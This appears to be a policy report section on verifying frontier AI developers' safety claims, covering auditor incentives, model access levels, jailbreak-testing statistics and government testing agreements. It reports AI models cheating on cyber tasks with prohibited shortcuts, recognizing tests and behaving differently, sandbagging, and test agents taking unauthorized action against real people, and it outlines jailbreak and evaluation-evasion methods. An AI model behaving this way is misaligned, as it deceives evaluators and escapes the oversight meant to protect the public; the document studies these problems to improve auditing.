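Better supervision gives auditors more reason to report problems. If the supervisor caught 20% of hidden problems, hiding one would cost an auditor with three clients $6 million on average, more than the $5 million cost of reporting it. Illinois doesn't license these auditors, so they can't lose a license for hiding a problem.

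Under an industry levy, all developers would pay into a fund, perhaps in proportion to their size, and an independent body would use the money to hire auditors and assign them. An auditor would no longer lose work by annoying a developer. Brundage and colleagues think that even a small levy could pay for a large expansion of the field. The weak point is the body that runs the fund, because if it belongs to the industry, the developers are still collectively the auditors' customer.

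Illinois already requires each large developer to pay its share of the state agency's cost of administering the act. The legislature could extend this levy to cover auditors' fees and let the agency assign the auditors.

Public funding would also remove the verifier's financial tie to developers. But taxpayers would then pay to check some very rich companies, and the verifier would depend on a yearly budget. A government that wants a domestic AI company to succeed can cut the funding of a verifier that keeps finding fault with that company. A levy fixed in law is somewhat harder to cut.

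Insurers could also pay for audits, since they have their own reason to want accurate ones, but only if they agree to cover AI risks. Customers in sensitive industries could share the cost. Brundage and colleagues do not recommend any payment model because they think there is too little evidence.

Who chooses the auditor probably matters more than who pays. Even if a levy funds the audits, an auditor picked by the developer risks losing its client after a bad report. Most of that risk disappears if a public agency assigns the auditor for several years and the developer pays it a fixed fee. All three American arrangements leave the choice to the developer.

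### Who reads the full report?

An auditor has to see trade secrets and details of security systems. A developer has fair reasons to keep these from the public, but less reason to keep them from every official. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full reports to the company's board and executives and, in some cases, to regulators, and giving everyone else a summary or a redacted copy.

In Illinois the auditor may see all materials it reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published, although the developer can require the auditor to read them on site and forbid it to take notes. Afterward the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted report. It sends the redacted version to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The developer makes the redactions itself and has to describe and justify them, but an official who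 sees only the redacted version can't easily tell whether a redaction hides a trade secret or an embarrassing failure.

DLA Piper notes that the law gives no state body an explicit right to an unredacted copy of an audit report. Legislators seem to have expected that officials would sometimes get one anyway, because the act exempts any unredacted report they hold from public records requests. Large developers must also regularly send the agency confidential summaries of the catastrophic risks from models they use internally, and the state must restrict these to staff who need to know. The same precautions seem adequate for audit reports.

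California's designated auditors must report each year to the agency and the legislature on their own methods, funding and governance, so the state will learn little about the developers from these reports. Under the White House Accord clauses quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the board committee receives the findings of internal and external auditors, but the clauses do not mention sending anything to the government. A conscientious board can correct a problem quickly, but outsiders will have to rely on the board's own account of whether it did.

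### What follows a bad report?

In Illinois, the attorney general can sue a developer that has broken its own framework or made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk, though a bad report is not itself an offense. The penalty is up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. The companies covered have revenues above $500 million, so the first fine can be at most 0.2% of a year's revenue. In the inspection game described earlier, penalties of this size would deter only false claims that earn the developer very little, unless customers and investors also react to the report. The public summary may therefore deter false claims more than the fine does.

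The developer also has some control over the standard. An auditor who checks whether a company follows its framework can't fail it for having a weak one, as long as the framework covers the topics listed in the act. A developer worried about its next audit can therefore promise less. Illinois makes companies publish a justification when they materially change a framework, which at least lets outsiders see the change. The accord has a similar weakness, because its outside auditor checks whether controls are "operating as intended" and the company sets the intended operation. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that there is no common testing method. The signatories are to meet regularly to set standards, so the companies will jointly write the rules that they pay auditors to apply.

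In California, if someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system against a standard identified under the law is relevant to the case but doesn't settle it. Earlier versions of the bill gave developers much more protection. The first version to cover AI gave them a defense against claims for injury or property damage if an approved body had certified the model, and a later one had courts presume that the developer had taken reasonable care unless the other side could show otherwise. Those versions would have given developers a strong reason to buy an audit, but also to look for the most lenient auditor, since even a carelessly issued certificate would have helped them a lot in court. The final version largely removes both incentives.

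### Two private checks

Private reviewers have already done some of this work without a license or legal mandate. METR reviewed Anthropic's pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that an AI model will deliberately undermine the people or organization using it. The report covered two older models, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. At Anthropic's request, METR examined the company's methods, test results, information about how it deployed the models, and descriptions of the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first audits at the lowest of their four levels of assurance, where the auditor still relies heavily on what the company provides. Three of them work at METR, so this is partly METR's view of its own work. A reviewer who reads a description of a safeguard can find gaps in the reasoning, but needs other evidence to know that the safeguard works as described.

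METR has also partly addressed the problem of redactions. In one case it read the unredacted version of a safety document and could then comment publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Readers still couldn't see the hidden passages, but they no longer had to rely only on the developer's word that there was a good reason to hide them. Illinois could ask its auditors to do the same at little cost.

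The review depended on an invitation from the developer. A developer that expects a bad result can choose not to invite a review, and even a cooperative one can limit what becomes public, as Anthropic did with METR's later work inside the company. An auditor who wants to be invited back may not object strongly.

METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to keep control of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in in August 2026. This check began with an incident rather than a company's report. METR published its findings the month after the break-in, which is fast for an outside inquiry and supports the argument that private groups can move quickly. But neither group can penalize a company, question its staff under oath or order it to hand over records.

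METR investigated the agents rather than OpenAI's conduct. To determine whether OpenAI's staff had taken reasonable care when they set up the test, an investigator would need internal messages, records of who approved the test, and interviews with people who might have reason to fear the findings. OpenAI could refuse to provide any of this to a nonprofit, but not to a public body with the legal power to demand it.

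## How much must a verifier be able to see?

A public body that can demand evidence must also know what evidence it needs, which depends on the claim. The company's records may be enough to check a claim about how it tested its model. For claims about capabilities and safeguards, the verifier's level of access to the model itself matters.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several kinds of access. With black-box access, a tester writes inputs and reads the outputs. Grey-box access adds some information from inside the model, such as the probability it assigns to each possible next word. White-box access covers the whole model, including its weights, so the tester can follow its computations and alter them. "Outside-the-box" access covers code, training data, documentation and the results of internal tests. As far as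 the public knew in early 2024, external audits of the leading models had mostly been black-box.

### From black box to white box

A verifier with black-box access can check a claimed test score by running the test again. It can do much less to check a claim that a model almost never does something. Suppose a developer states that its model has less than a one-in-a-million chance of answering a particular question with a certain recipe for a poison. A verifier that can only sample answers would need about three million of them, none containing the recipe, to be reasonably sure the claim is true.

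Casper and colleagues argue more generally that no finite number of queries can guarantee that a model has no failures, unless the tester makes further assumptions. The tester also can't examine the parts of a system separately, and so can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter around it. And a developer that knows the test questions can train the model to answer them well without fixing the underlying fault.

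According to Casper and colleagues, Google argued the opposite in 2021 while lobbying over the EU's AI law. It claimed that there would always be better ways to verify an AI system than direct access to its source code, such as auditing its inputs and outputs. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) takes a middle position, treating black-box access as the minimum for an informative audit. The paper notes that black-box access lets the auditor examine the actual system, use the same method on any kind of model, and easily repeat a query. It also lists as an advantage that the results show how the system would behave in practice, but this holds only if the model behaves the same way when tested as in use.

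Grey-box access makes the poison claim much easier to check. A language model writes text one word or part of a word at a time, and each piece has a probability that depends on the text before it. If the developer's interface gives these probabilities for text the tester supplies, the tester can submit a recipe and multiply the probabilities of its pieces to get the chance of that exact answer in one pass. The result covers only that wording, though, and a recipe can be worded in countless ways.

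*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also classes fine-tuning on the tester's own data as grey-box access, whereas the 2024 paper placed it closer to white-box. Stephen Casper co-wrote both papers. Fine-tuning is a short extra round of training. It can help testers check a developer's claim to have removed dangerous knowledge from a model, rather than just trained the model not to reveal it. If a handful of examples brings the knowledge back, the model probably still had it. If it takes a large set of examples, the evidence is weaker, because the tester may have taught the model something new.

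Grey-box access leaves open whether a model behaves well in general or only when it recognizes a test, but a white-box tester has a way to find out. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognized a test. Adjusting the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it runs, made it behave during the test as it did with real users. Hua and colleagues knew what to look for because they had trained the behavior into the model, whereas a verifier examining a developer's real model would first have to find any such behavior.

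White-box access also helps verifiers check claims about why a model answers as it does. In an example from Casper and colleagues, an auditor wants to know whether a model panders to its users' politics. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect examples of answers, but white-box access lets the auditor check whether the model's internal state contains enough information to tell a conservative user from a liberal one. If that information is missing, the model can't be pandering. Finding it wouldn't settle the question, because the model may still treat all users alike, so the auditor would have to investigate further.

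A white-box tester can also search for weaknesses faster, by calculating how small changes to an input would affect the output instead of guessing. Researchers developed some of the most effective early attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 using an open-source model, then tried them on the closed ones. But in 2024 researchers still couldn't analyze a large model thoroughly, so white-box access couldn't prove that a model was safe. Charnock and colleagues wrote in January 2026 that outside evaluators had not yet tried white-box access on a closed model. The evidence for its benefits therefore comes from models whose weights are public. This is decent evidence about the methods, but it doesn't show much about how white-box access would work inside a company.

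Even a model's complete weights don't record what the developer did with them, so a verifier can't use them to check whether the company reported all its tests or has a riskier model in internal use. An auditor may correctly find that the best-known product is well controlled but miss a less restricted version running elsewhere in the company, a mistake Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness." To avoid this, the auditor needs interviews with staff and an account of how the company has used its computing power.

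### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which combine access to the models with access to the company. Each level includes the access from the levels below it. The last column gives the paper's estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Duration | Access | Methods | What it can rule out | When feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions, with reasoning traces and the option to switch off filters; some internal information | Tests for dangerous capabilities; limited attacks on safeguards; interviews with key staff | Glaring faults and some honest errors, but no intentional concealment | Now |
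| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Grey-box access to key systems; safety documents, incident records and staff from several departments | Repeating a sample of the company's own tests; longer attacks; checking that the tested model is the deployed one | Negligence and cherry-picked results in the areas examined, but not sophisticated fraud or secret training runs | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models; any record, decision or relevant employee | Continuous monitoring; study of the models' internals; accounting for computing power | Most concealment, including major secret training runs, but not deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Uncertain, possibly early 2027 |
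| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident logs; inspections of physical sites at short notice | Several independent teams; tests of the hardware; rewards for whistleblowers | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret training runs, but not entirely new methods of evasion | Uncertain, possibly late 2027 |

The dates for the top two levels assume heavy investment soon. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for all developers of the most capable systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the higher levels several million dollars a year, though they describe these estimates as very uncertain. These amounts are small for the companies concerned, so cost is a poor reason to stop at AAL-1.

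In the same month, Charnock and colleagues wrote that grey-box access with substantial information was "clearly within reach" of the leading developers. Companies had already provided most components of this access, including fine-tuning and word probabilities, but to different outsiders at different times. The technical part of AAL-2 therefore looks achievable.

METR's 11-week stay at Anthropic is some evidence about the organizational part, since METR had the kind of inside access that an AAL-2 auditor would have. But METR's conclusion was about the pace of AI development, so it can't be used to judge whether the company's safeguards work or whether the models it tests are the ones it sells. AAL-3 is a much bigger step because a company would have to let auditors look at anything they liked for years, and better technology alone won't make a company agree to that.

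### What testers ask for

A refusal by the finished product doesn't show what would happen if someone bypassed the safeguards or stole the weights. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse harmful requests, and for permission to switch off the filters. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers frequently provide CAISI with models that have reduced or removed safeguards, and the center had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026.

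Testing such versions is risky. UK AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cyber test with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. On July 28, 2026, the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers from its research systems, and it found that AI agents had taken sustained, unauthorized action against real people and organizations. The institute announced security changes to its test environment on October 1 and acknowledged that work remained. Developers can reasonably ask a verifier to show that it can contain a dangerous version before they hand one over.

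Testers also want to read reasoning traces, the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers. A trace can help a tester distinguish a model that can't do a task from one that is refusing or holding back. It can also expose cheating. UK AISI tested five models on cyber tasks and found that all of them sometimes used prohibited shortcuts, in 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview and up to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*. Someone who saw only the scores could mistake a shortcut for skill at the intended task. Traces are incomplete, though, since a model can act for reasons it never writes down.

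Time also affects the results. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, shorter than even the few weeks typical of AAL-1. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can run the tests they already have, but usually can't design new ones or repeat those that went wrong, so they are likely to underestimate the model. A post listed in UK AISI's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that agents' measured abilities change when testers let them use more computing power. Testers who are short of time may not try this.

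A longer test may also force the developer to delay the model's release. If the developer keeps training the model during the test, the results will apply to an old version, so the testers need proof that the model they tested is the one released.

The developer could publish a hash of the weights file, a short code that is calculated from the file and changes if anyone alters it. But outsiders can't see which file the company's servers are running. Even if the weights stay the same, a system can become more dangerous if the developer relaxes a filter or gives the model a new tool, a problem that Brundage and colleagues call configuration drift.

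Comparing answers gives a tester some evidence of whether the deployed model is the one that was tested. Suppose, for illustration, that the tested model answers "yes" to a certain question 70% of the time and the deployed model does so 60% of the time. With about 350 answers from each, the tester has an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Asking many questions can reveal smaller differences, and Brundage and colleagues expect AAL-2 auditors to develop statistical signatures for this purpose. Two models with matching signatures could still differ on rare inputs that nobody tried.

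### How many failed attacks are enough?

Suppose a developer claims that fewer than 0.1% of attempts to get around a safeguard succeed. How many attempts must a tester make, with none succeeding, before believing this?

Let p be the true failure rate. If the attempts are independent, the safeguard holds against one attempt with probability 1 − p and against all n attempts with probability (1 − p)^n. The tester wants n to be large enough that a safeguard with a failure rate of 0.1% would have only a 5% chance of such a clean record:

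(1 − 0.001)^n = 0.05

n = ln 0.05 / ln 0.999 ≈ 2,995

To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, the tester needs about 3,000 attempts without a failure. If the rate were 0.1% or higher, that many attempts would produce no failures at most 5% of the time, which is different from saying that the claim has a 95% chance of being true.

For small failure rates, the number of clean attempts needed (n) is roughly 3 divided by the claimed failure rate (p). A claimed rate of 0.01% takes about 30,000 clean attempts, and a claimed rate of one in a million takes three million, which is where the figure for the poison recipe came from. If the safeguard fails once during the test, the tester needs about 4,700 attempts in total to support the 0.1% claim.

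A computer can make 3,000 attempts for little money with only black-box access, but the attempts need to test different ideas. Three thousand rewordings of one request reveal much less, because a safeguard that stops one rewording will probably stop most of the others. The number of successful attacks also depends on how often people attack the system. With a failure rate of 0.1%, a million attempts would produce about a thousand successes.

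The bigger problem is that the calculation holds only if future attempts resemble the tester's, and an attacker looks for approaches that work. Suppose there are 10,000 possible approaches, of which five always succeed and the rest always fail. An approach chosen at random succeeds 0.05% of the time, so the developer's claim is true, and a tester who makes 3,000 random attempts has about a 22% chance of seeing no failure. An attacker who tries the approaches one after another will find one that works after about 1,700 attempts on average. From then on, the failure rate is 100% rather than 0.05% for that attacker and for anyone who reads about the approach online and uses it.

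Real attackers can do better than that because they learn from each refusal what to change. In February 2026, UK AISI introduced Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated technique that it says generates universal jailbreaks (ones that work for many different requests) against the best-defended systems. An attacker with such a tool doesn't have to be patient or especially skilled.

A verifier gets better evidence by attacking the safeguard in the same way, with skilled people who adapt. The useful result is then how much work a successful attack took. "Five experts found no universal jailbreak in 1,000 hours" would be more informative than "3,000 attempts failed", though another expert might still find one. Deeper access lets testers search more thoroughly in the same time. According to Charnock and colleagues, OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI the scores that their filters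 assign to individual requests. Testers can use these scores to see which blocked requests nearly got through, and refine those.

### Models that recognize tests

Extra attempts don't help if the model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a model misbehaves in 2% of real tasks, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will then find misbehavior in only 0.4% of their tests. If they run a thousand times as many, they will still find a rate of about 0.4% and be more confident in that wrong figure.

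Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) made the most systematic recent measurements in *EvalDetectBench*, a paper with two authors from UK AISI. They collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use, and asked 12 models which were which. They scored each model by AUROC, the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. The results ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. Among the closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest from each company scored highest, so later models may well score higher.

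The exact figures depend on the method. Changing the questions put to a model moved its score by up to 0.08, more than half the gap between the best and worst models. The figures also depended on which model had produced the real-use records, because all the judges found conversations with Claude models more lifelike than those with GPT or Gemini models. Li and colleagues adjusted for both effects. Models do much better than chance regardless of these details, but their ranking might depend on them.

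The study measured how well a model can spot tests when asked, which is different from wondering about them unprompted or changing its behavior. UK AISI found that a preview version of Claude Opus 4.5 raised the subject unprompted less than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could distinguish tests from real use when asked. A model's failure to mention a test is therefore poor evidence that it hasn't noticed one. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) reports an extremely low rate of visible remarks about being tested, but says it is likely that models are sometimes aware without revealing it in their traces.

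Researchers disagree about how much a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that spontaneously mentioned a test refused more often and got inflated safety scores. The type of request could explain this, since a blatantly harmful question both looks like a test and invites a refusal. The paper also cites stronger causal evidence from experiments in which changing the internal signals associated with awareness changed the model's compliance with harmful requests. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* reports that Knecht and colleagues found that reasoning models' statements that they are being tested have little effect on what they do. Both findings could be right about different models, so a verifier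 can't safely assume either for a new one.

The error can also go in either direction. A model may behave better in a test because its answers could affect its later training, or worse because it has noticed that it is in a simulation where its actions harm nobody. In a test of dangerous skills, it may deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. So a verifier who suspects that a model has recognized the test can't just raise or lower the score. One outside evaluator declined to issue any assessment of a model's alignment (how well its goals match those its developer intended) because the model appeared to recognize the evaluation.

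Volkswagen's engineers wrote software to detect emissions tests, but a model can learn to recognize tests without anyone intending it. Testers can make this harder by removing clues, though that takes some effort. When UK AISI put an open-source agent called OpenClaw into one of its closed test environments, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research, despite initial countermeasures. Developers could help by providing records of real use, with personal details removed, so that testers can build more realistic tasks. If a test can't be made realistic enough, testers need white-box access to suppress the model's awareness that it is being tested, with the difficulties described earlier.

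### Trade secrets, stolen weights and lawsuits

Developers have some good reasons to limit access. An outsider who can see the probabilities a model assigns to individual words may be able to work out details of its size and design. Testers who work for several companies could carry know-how from one to another, perhaps unintentionally. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be the greater risk, since developers regularly recruit each other's researchers. This is a fair reply about know-how, but it doesn't address the risk that a company's entire training method could leak from a testing institute with poor security.

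Theft of the weights would be worse. White-box access could make it easier even if the tester never receives the file, because someone with enough internal data may be able to reconstruct some or all of the weights. The worry is plausible, since Brundage and colleagues report that at least two leading AI companies have already had research secrets stolen.

The legal objections are more varied. Privacy law restricts who may see some training data, and export controls can prevent foreign nationals from seeing certain technical information, which matters if a British institute wants to test an American model. A tester's report could also embarrass the company or help someone who sues it. The parties can address some of these problems in an access agreement, but a tester's promise of confidentiality won't necessarily stop a court from ordering the company to hand over the report.

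One technical option is to keep the model on the developer's servers and let testers send it instructions through a controlled interface. Casper and colleagues call this "de facto white-box" access if testers can run any procedure on the model but can't copy it. In one version, the tester develops the procedure on a mock model and then submits it to run on the real one. It is hard to decide which requests are safe. Sharing a small sample of the weights may be harmless, but some calculations that look harmless would let a tester reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues suggest letting the developer object to a request and having someone else rule on the objection.

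Another option is a secure room at the company. Testers read documents or work with the full model on monitored computers that have no outside connection, and they leave the material behind. Companies negotiating a merger already use similar "clean rooms" to examine each other's secrets. These rooms especially suit safety documents and records of decisions, because reading them takes little equipment. But the developer may be able to watch what the testers do and prepare the next model for the same tests. Brundage and colleagues want test environments that prevent the company from observing or influencing the work.

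Secure hardware could protect both the developer's model and the tester's questions. A secure enclave is an isolated part of a computer that even the computer's owner can't read, and it can prove to outsiders which program it is running. The developer loads the model, the tester loads the questions, and only the agreed results come out. This would help a government whose questions about nuclear weapons are classified, and any tester who doesn't want developers to train on its questions. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has tested its open-source software for this, PySyft, with Anthropic and UK AISI on NVIDIA H100 chips. The tests so far have used only small AI systems that were not in commercial use.

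CAISI is now working on this too. NIST's *Announcement* (March 27, 2026) describes a research agreement with OpenMined on evaluations in which the model, the data or the test has to stay confidential. PySyft lets researchers analyze non-public data without seeing it or getting a copy, as ExecutiveGov's *NIST's CAISI Collaborates With OpenMined to Develop Privacy-Preserving Methods for AI Evaluations* explains. The partners plan to use their findings to inform voluntary standards. The agreement shows that the American government takes the approach seriously, but it isn't evidence that the approach works on the largest models. Charnock and colleagues think privacy-preserving tools probably have to become more efficient for large computations, and easier to run, before testers can rely on them at scale.

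An enclave also solves only part of the problem. It can show that a certain model got a certain score, but the developer still chooses which model to load, so the verifier needs a way to match that model to the one on sale. The verifier would also still have to interview engineers to find out why the company skipped a test.

The security objection is weak for most of what testers ask for. Developers can provide reasoning traces, a few more weeks of testing and a version of the model without filters, all without handing over the weights, and they have already provided each of these to somebody. The objection is much stronger against white-box access to the newest models, at least until someone has tried the secure methods at full scale. Brundage and colleagues propose that when a company refuses access without adequate justification, the auditor should count the refusal against it, as financial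 auditors do. This needs no new technology, but the public will learn of the refusal only if the verifier is free to publish it.

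## What do access agreements between governments and AI companies say?

A verifier's agreement with a developer partly determines what the verifier may publish, including refusals. Most such agreements are memoranda of understanding, which are written statements of intended cooperation that courts usually can't enforce. Britain has published three memoranda with developers, but they contain almost no terms on testing. The United States has more detailed arrangements but has not published their texts.

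| Date | Arrangement | Text |
|---|---|---|
| August 2024 | US institute with OpenAI and with Anthropic | Secret |
| By January 2025 | US institute with xAI | Secret |
| February 2025 | UK with Anthropic | Public |
| July 2025 | UK with OpenAI | Public |
| December 2025 | UK with Google DeepMind | Public |
| April 2026 | Australia with Anthropic | Public |
| May 2026 | CAISI with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI; new terms for OpenAI and Anthropic | Secret |
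| June 2026 | US executive order on model testing | Public |
| August 2026 | US voluntary framework under that order | Secret |

### From Bletchley to the first American agreements

At the Bletchley summit in November 2023, leading developers agreed to let governments help test their models before and after release. The pledge wasn't a contract, and it left practical terms open, including which models it covered and when testing would begin. In April 2024, Politico reported that most of the big developers had still not given the British institute access to their models before release. Because the pledge's terms were so open, it was hard to say that any particular company had broken it.

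The US Department of Commerce's *U.S. and UK Announce Partnership on Science of AI Safety* describes a 2024 memorandum under which the two governments' institutes would work together on developing tests, sharing information and exchanging staff. The memorandum followed up on commitments made at the summit, but an agreement between governments can't oblige a company to hand over a model.

The American institute announced agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology. The agreements led to some access. When Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, it said both the American and British institutes had tested the model before deployment, according to Axios' *Elon Musk deal with AI safety office persists amid DOGE scrutiny*.

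The same article reports that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, also signed a memorandum with the American institute under President Biden. Neither side announced it, so xAI faced no public pressure to honor it. The public learned of it in March 2025, when Biden's former adviser Ben Buchanan mentioned it on a podcast. By then xAI had released a new model, Grok 3, and it was unclear whether the institute had tested the model.

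### Britain's published memoranda

In the UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025), the two sides agree to continue their research, through UK AISI, on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems. The memorandum does not mention access to models. The government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* (2025) is hardly more specific. It says the cooperation "may include" a new program for sharing technical information and joint safety research. OpenAI describes the terms as "non-binding commitments to explore".

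The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between the UK and Google DeepMind* (2025) contains the strongest promise, which is that the company will give UK AISI "priority technical access to its frontier models". The company will also share information on signs of accelerating AI progress, economic effects and new security risks. This is more useful than a promise to explore something, but the text doesn't define "priority" or state whether access comes before release.

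Most of the text in the three memoranda concerns other matters, such as AI in public services, scientific research and, in OpenAI's case, infrastructure. The same department was therefore seeking both a company's investment or help and access for the institute that tests its models. Officials who want the investment or help may not press hard for access. Each memorandum contains a sentence meant to keep it separate from government purchasing, but that sentence addresses only part of this problem.

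UK AISI may have agreed testing terms with the companies even though the memoranda don't include them. Each memorandum is "without prejudice" to binding agreements, so more detailed contracts may exist alongside it. *Deepening our partnership with the UK AI Security Institute* (Isaac and Larter, 2025) announced a memorandum between Google DeepMind and the institute on basic security and safety research. The institute had also tested models from all three companies, which would have been difficult without agreeing some practical terms, but those terms aren't public.

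The Australian Government (2026) followed the British pattern by publishing a memorandum with Anthropic that records a "shared understanding and intent" to pursue AI's benefits and keep Australians safe.

### The American agreements of May 2026

On May 5, 2026, CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, they provide for evaluations before release, assessments afterward and joint research, and allow testing in classified environments. CAISI had renegotiated its older agreements to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI plan. A spokesperson confirmed to Axios that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic were continuing under "updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*).

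Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* concluded that every major American developer was now taking part. That count leaves out Meta, which signed the White House accord in September. It also shows only that each company had signed something. Jurnalul's *Guvernul SUA intensifică supravegherea inteligenței artificiale dezvoltate de companiile tech* points out that officials didn't disclose which models they had tested or what they had changed in the older agreements. The new terms could give testers more or less access than the old ones.

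Later that month, the Commerce Department removed the section of its website on the three new agreements and gave no explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. Copies of the announcement survive, and there is no evidence that the agreements ended. But the announcement was the main official account of what the companies had agreed to, and without the text of the agreements, readers couldn't tell whether the department had changed its policy.

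### The executive order and the missing framework

President Trump signed an executive order on model testing, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, on June 2, 2026. It gave agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring models' advanced cyber capabilities, with a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". By the same deadline, agencies had to design a voluntary framework through which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access to it, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who would get the model early.

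The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) emphasizes that the NSA is an intelligence agency rather than a civilian body such as NIST. The NSA is a sensible choice for judging models' hacking skills because it understands hacking well, but its role makes secrecy more likely.

Under President Trump's AI executive order, the government can have access to a model for "up to 30 days" before the developer plans to release it to other trusted partners. An earlier draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports that one early draft would have made the process mandatory.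 The signed order explicitly does not create a license or clearance requirement.

The White House announced on August 3 that it had finished the framework on time. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reports that these companies and Meta had not seen the details before a meeting on August 4. Both reports could be right if the final version differed from the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the evaluations already under way.

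Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported, citing three sources, that there was no plan to publish the framework. The order doesn't classify the framework, but a White House official said the government need not broadcast things to everyone "just because things are unclassified". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported on September 10 that the framework was still unpublished, and the White House doesn't appear to have released it since.

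Later in September, President Trump and six companies signed the White House accord, which relies on self-monitoring and outside auditors. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes this as a move away from the government scrutiny in the June order. On December 3, the signatories set deadlines for carrying out the accord, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). They are to form internal teams and hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. None of these steps gives government testers access to a model. There is no public sign that Trump has withdrawn the June order, so both arrangements seem to be in effect.

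Keeping the test questions secret is reasonable, because a developer could train its models on them. A secret threshold is also defensible, since foreign intelligence services would learn from a public one what American officials consider dangerous. But rules on how long a test lasts, what a company must keep confidential or who may publish the results could be made public without revealing the questions or the threshold.

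The secrecy also puts smaller developers at a disadvantage, because they have to decide whether to volunteer for the process without seeing terms that their larger rivals have seen. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reports that critics warn the government may be quietly deciding who gets a head start. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that outsiders won't know the evaluation criteria, the trusted partners or even which companies are invited to take part.

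### Weak and strong clauses

None of these arrangements gives a government an easy way to make a developer comply, but precise wording makes it clear when a developer has broken a promise. A developer that gives testers three days, for example, would break a promise of "at least 20 working days" but keep a promise of "up to 30 days". If the text is public, customers, journalists and legislators can also check whether the developer kept its promise.

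The table compares weak and strong versions of nine clauses. The weak wording on time comes from the executive order, and the wording on models is close to Google DeepMind's promise to Britain. The rest is invented for illustration.

| Clause | Weak | Strong |
|---|---|---|
| Models and versions | Access to "frontier models" | Every model above a stated capability level, including models for internal use, and the exact version planned for release |
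| Notice and time | "Up to 30 days" before release | Two months' notice and at least 20 working days of testing, counted from working access to the final version |
| Safeguards | "Suitable" versions | The version as sold, plus one without filters or training to refuse |
| Confidentiality | Everything shared is confidential | Listed secrets are confidential; the test's existence and length and any refusal of access are not |
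| Publication | By mutual consent | The institute publishes within 30 days of release; the developer may only ask it to remove listed secrets |
| Sharing | With "relevant partners" | With named agencies and allied institutes, for safety purposes; urgent warnings need no consent |
| Containment and liability | "Reasonable precautions" | Agreed isolation, logs and stop procedure; notice of an escape within 24 hours; a rule on who pays |
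| Response to findings | The developer will "consider feedback" | A written reply to each serious finding before release, and a retest of each repair |
| Ending | Either side may leave at any time | Six months' public notice; current tests continue and the right to publish survives |

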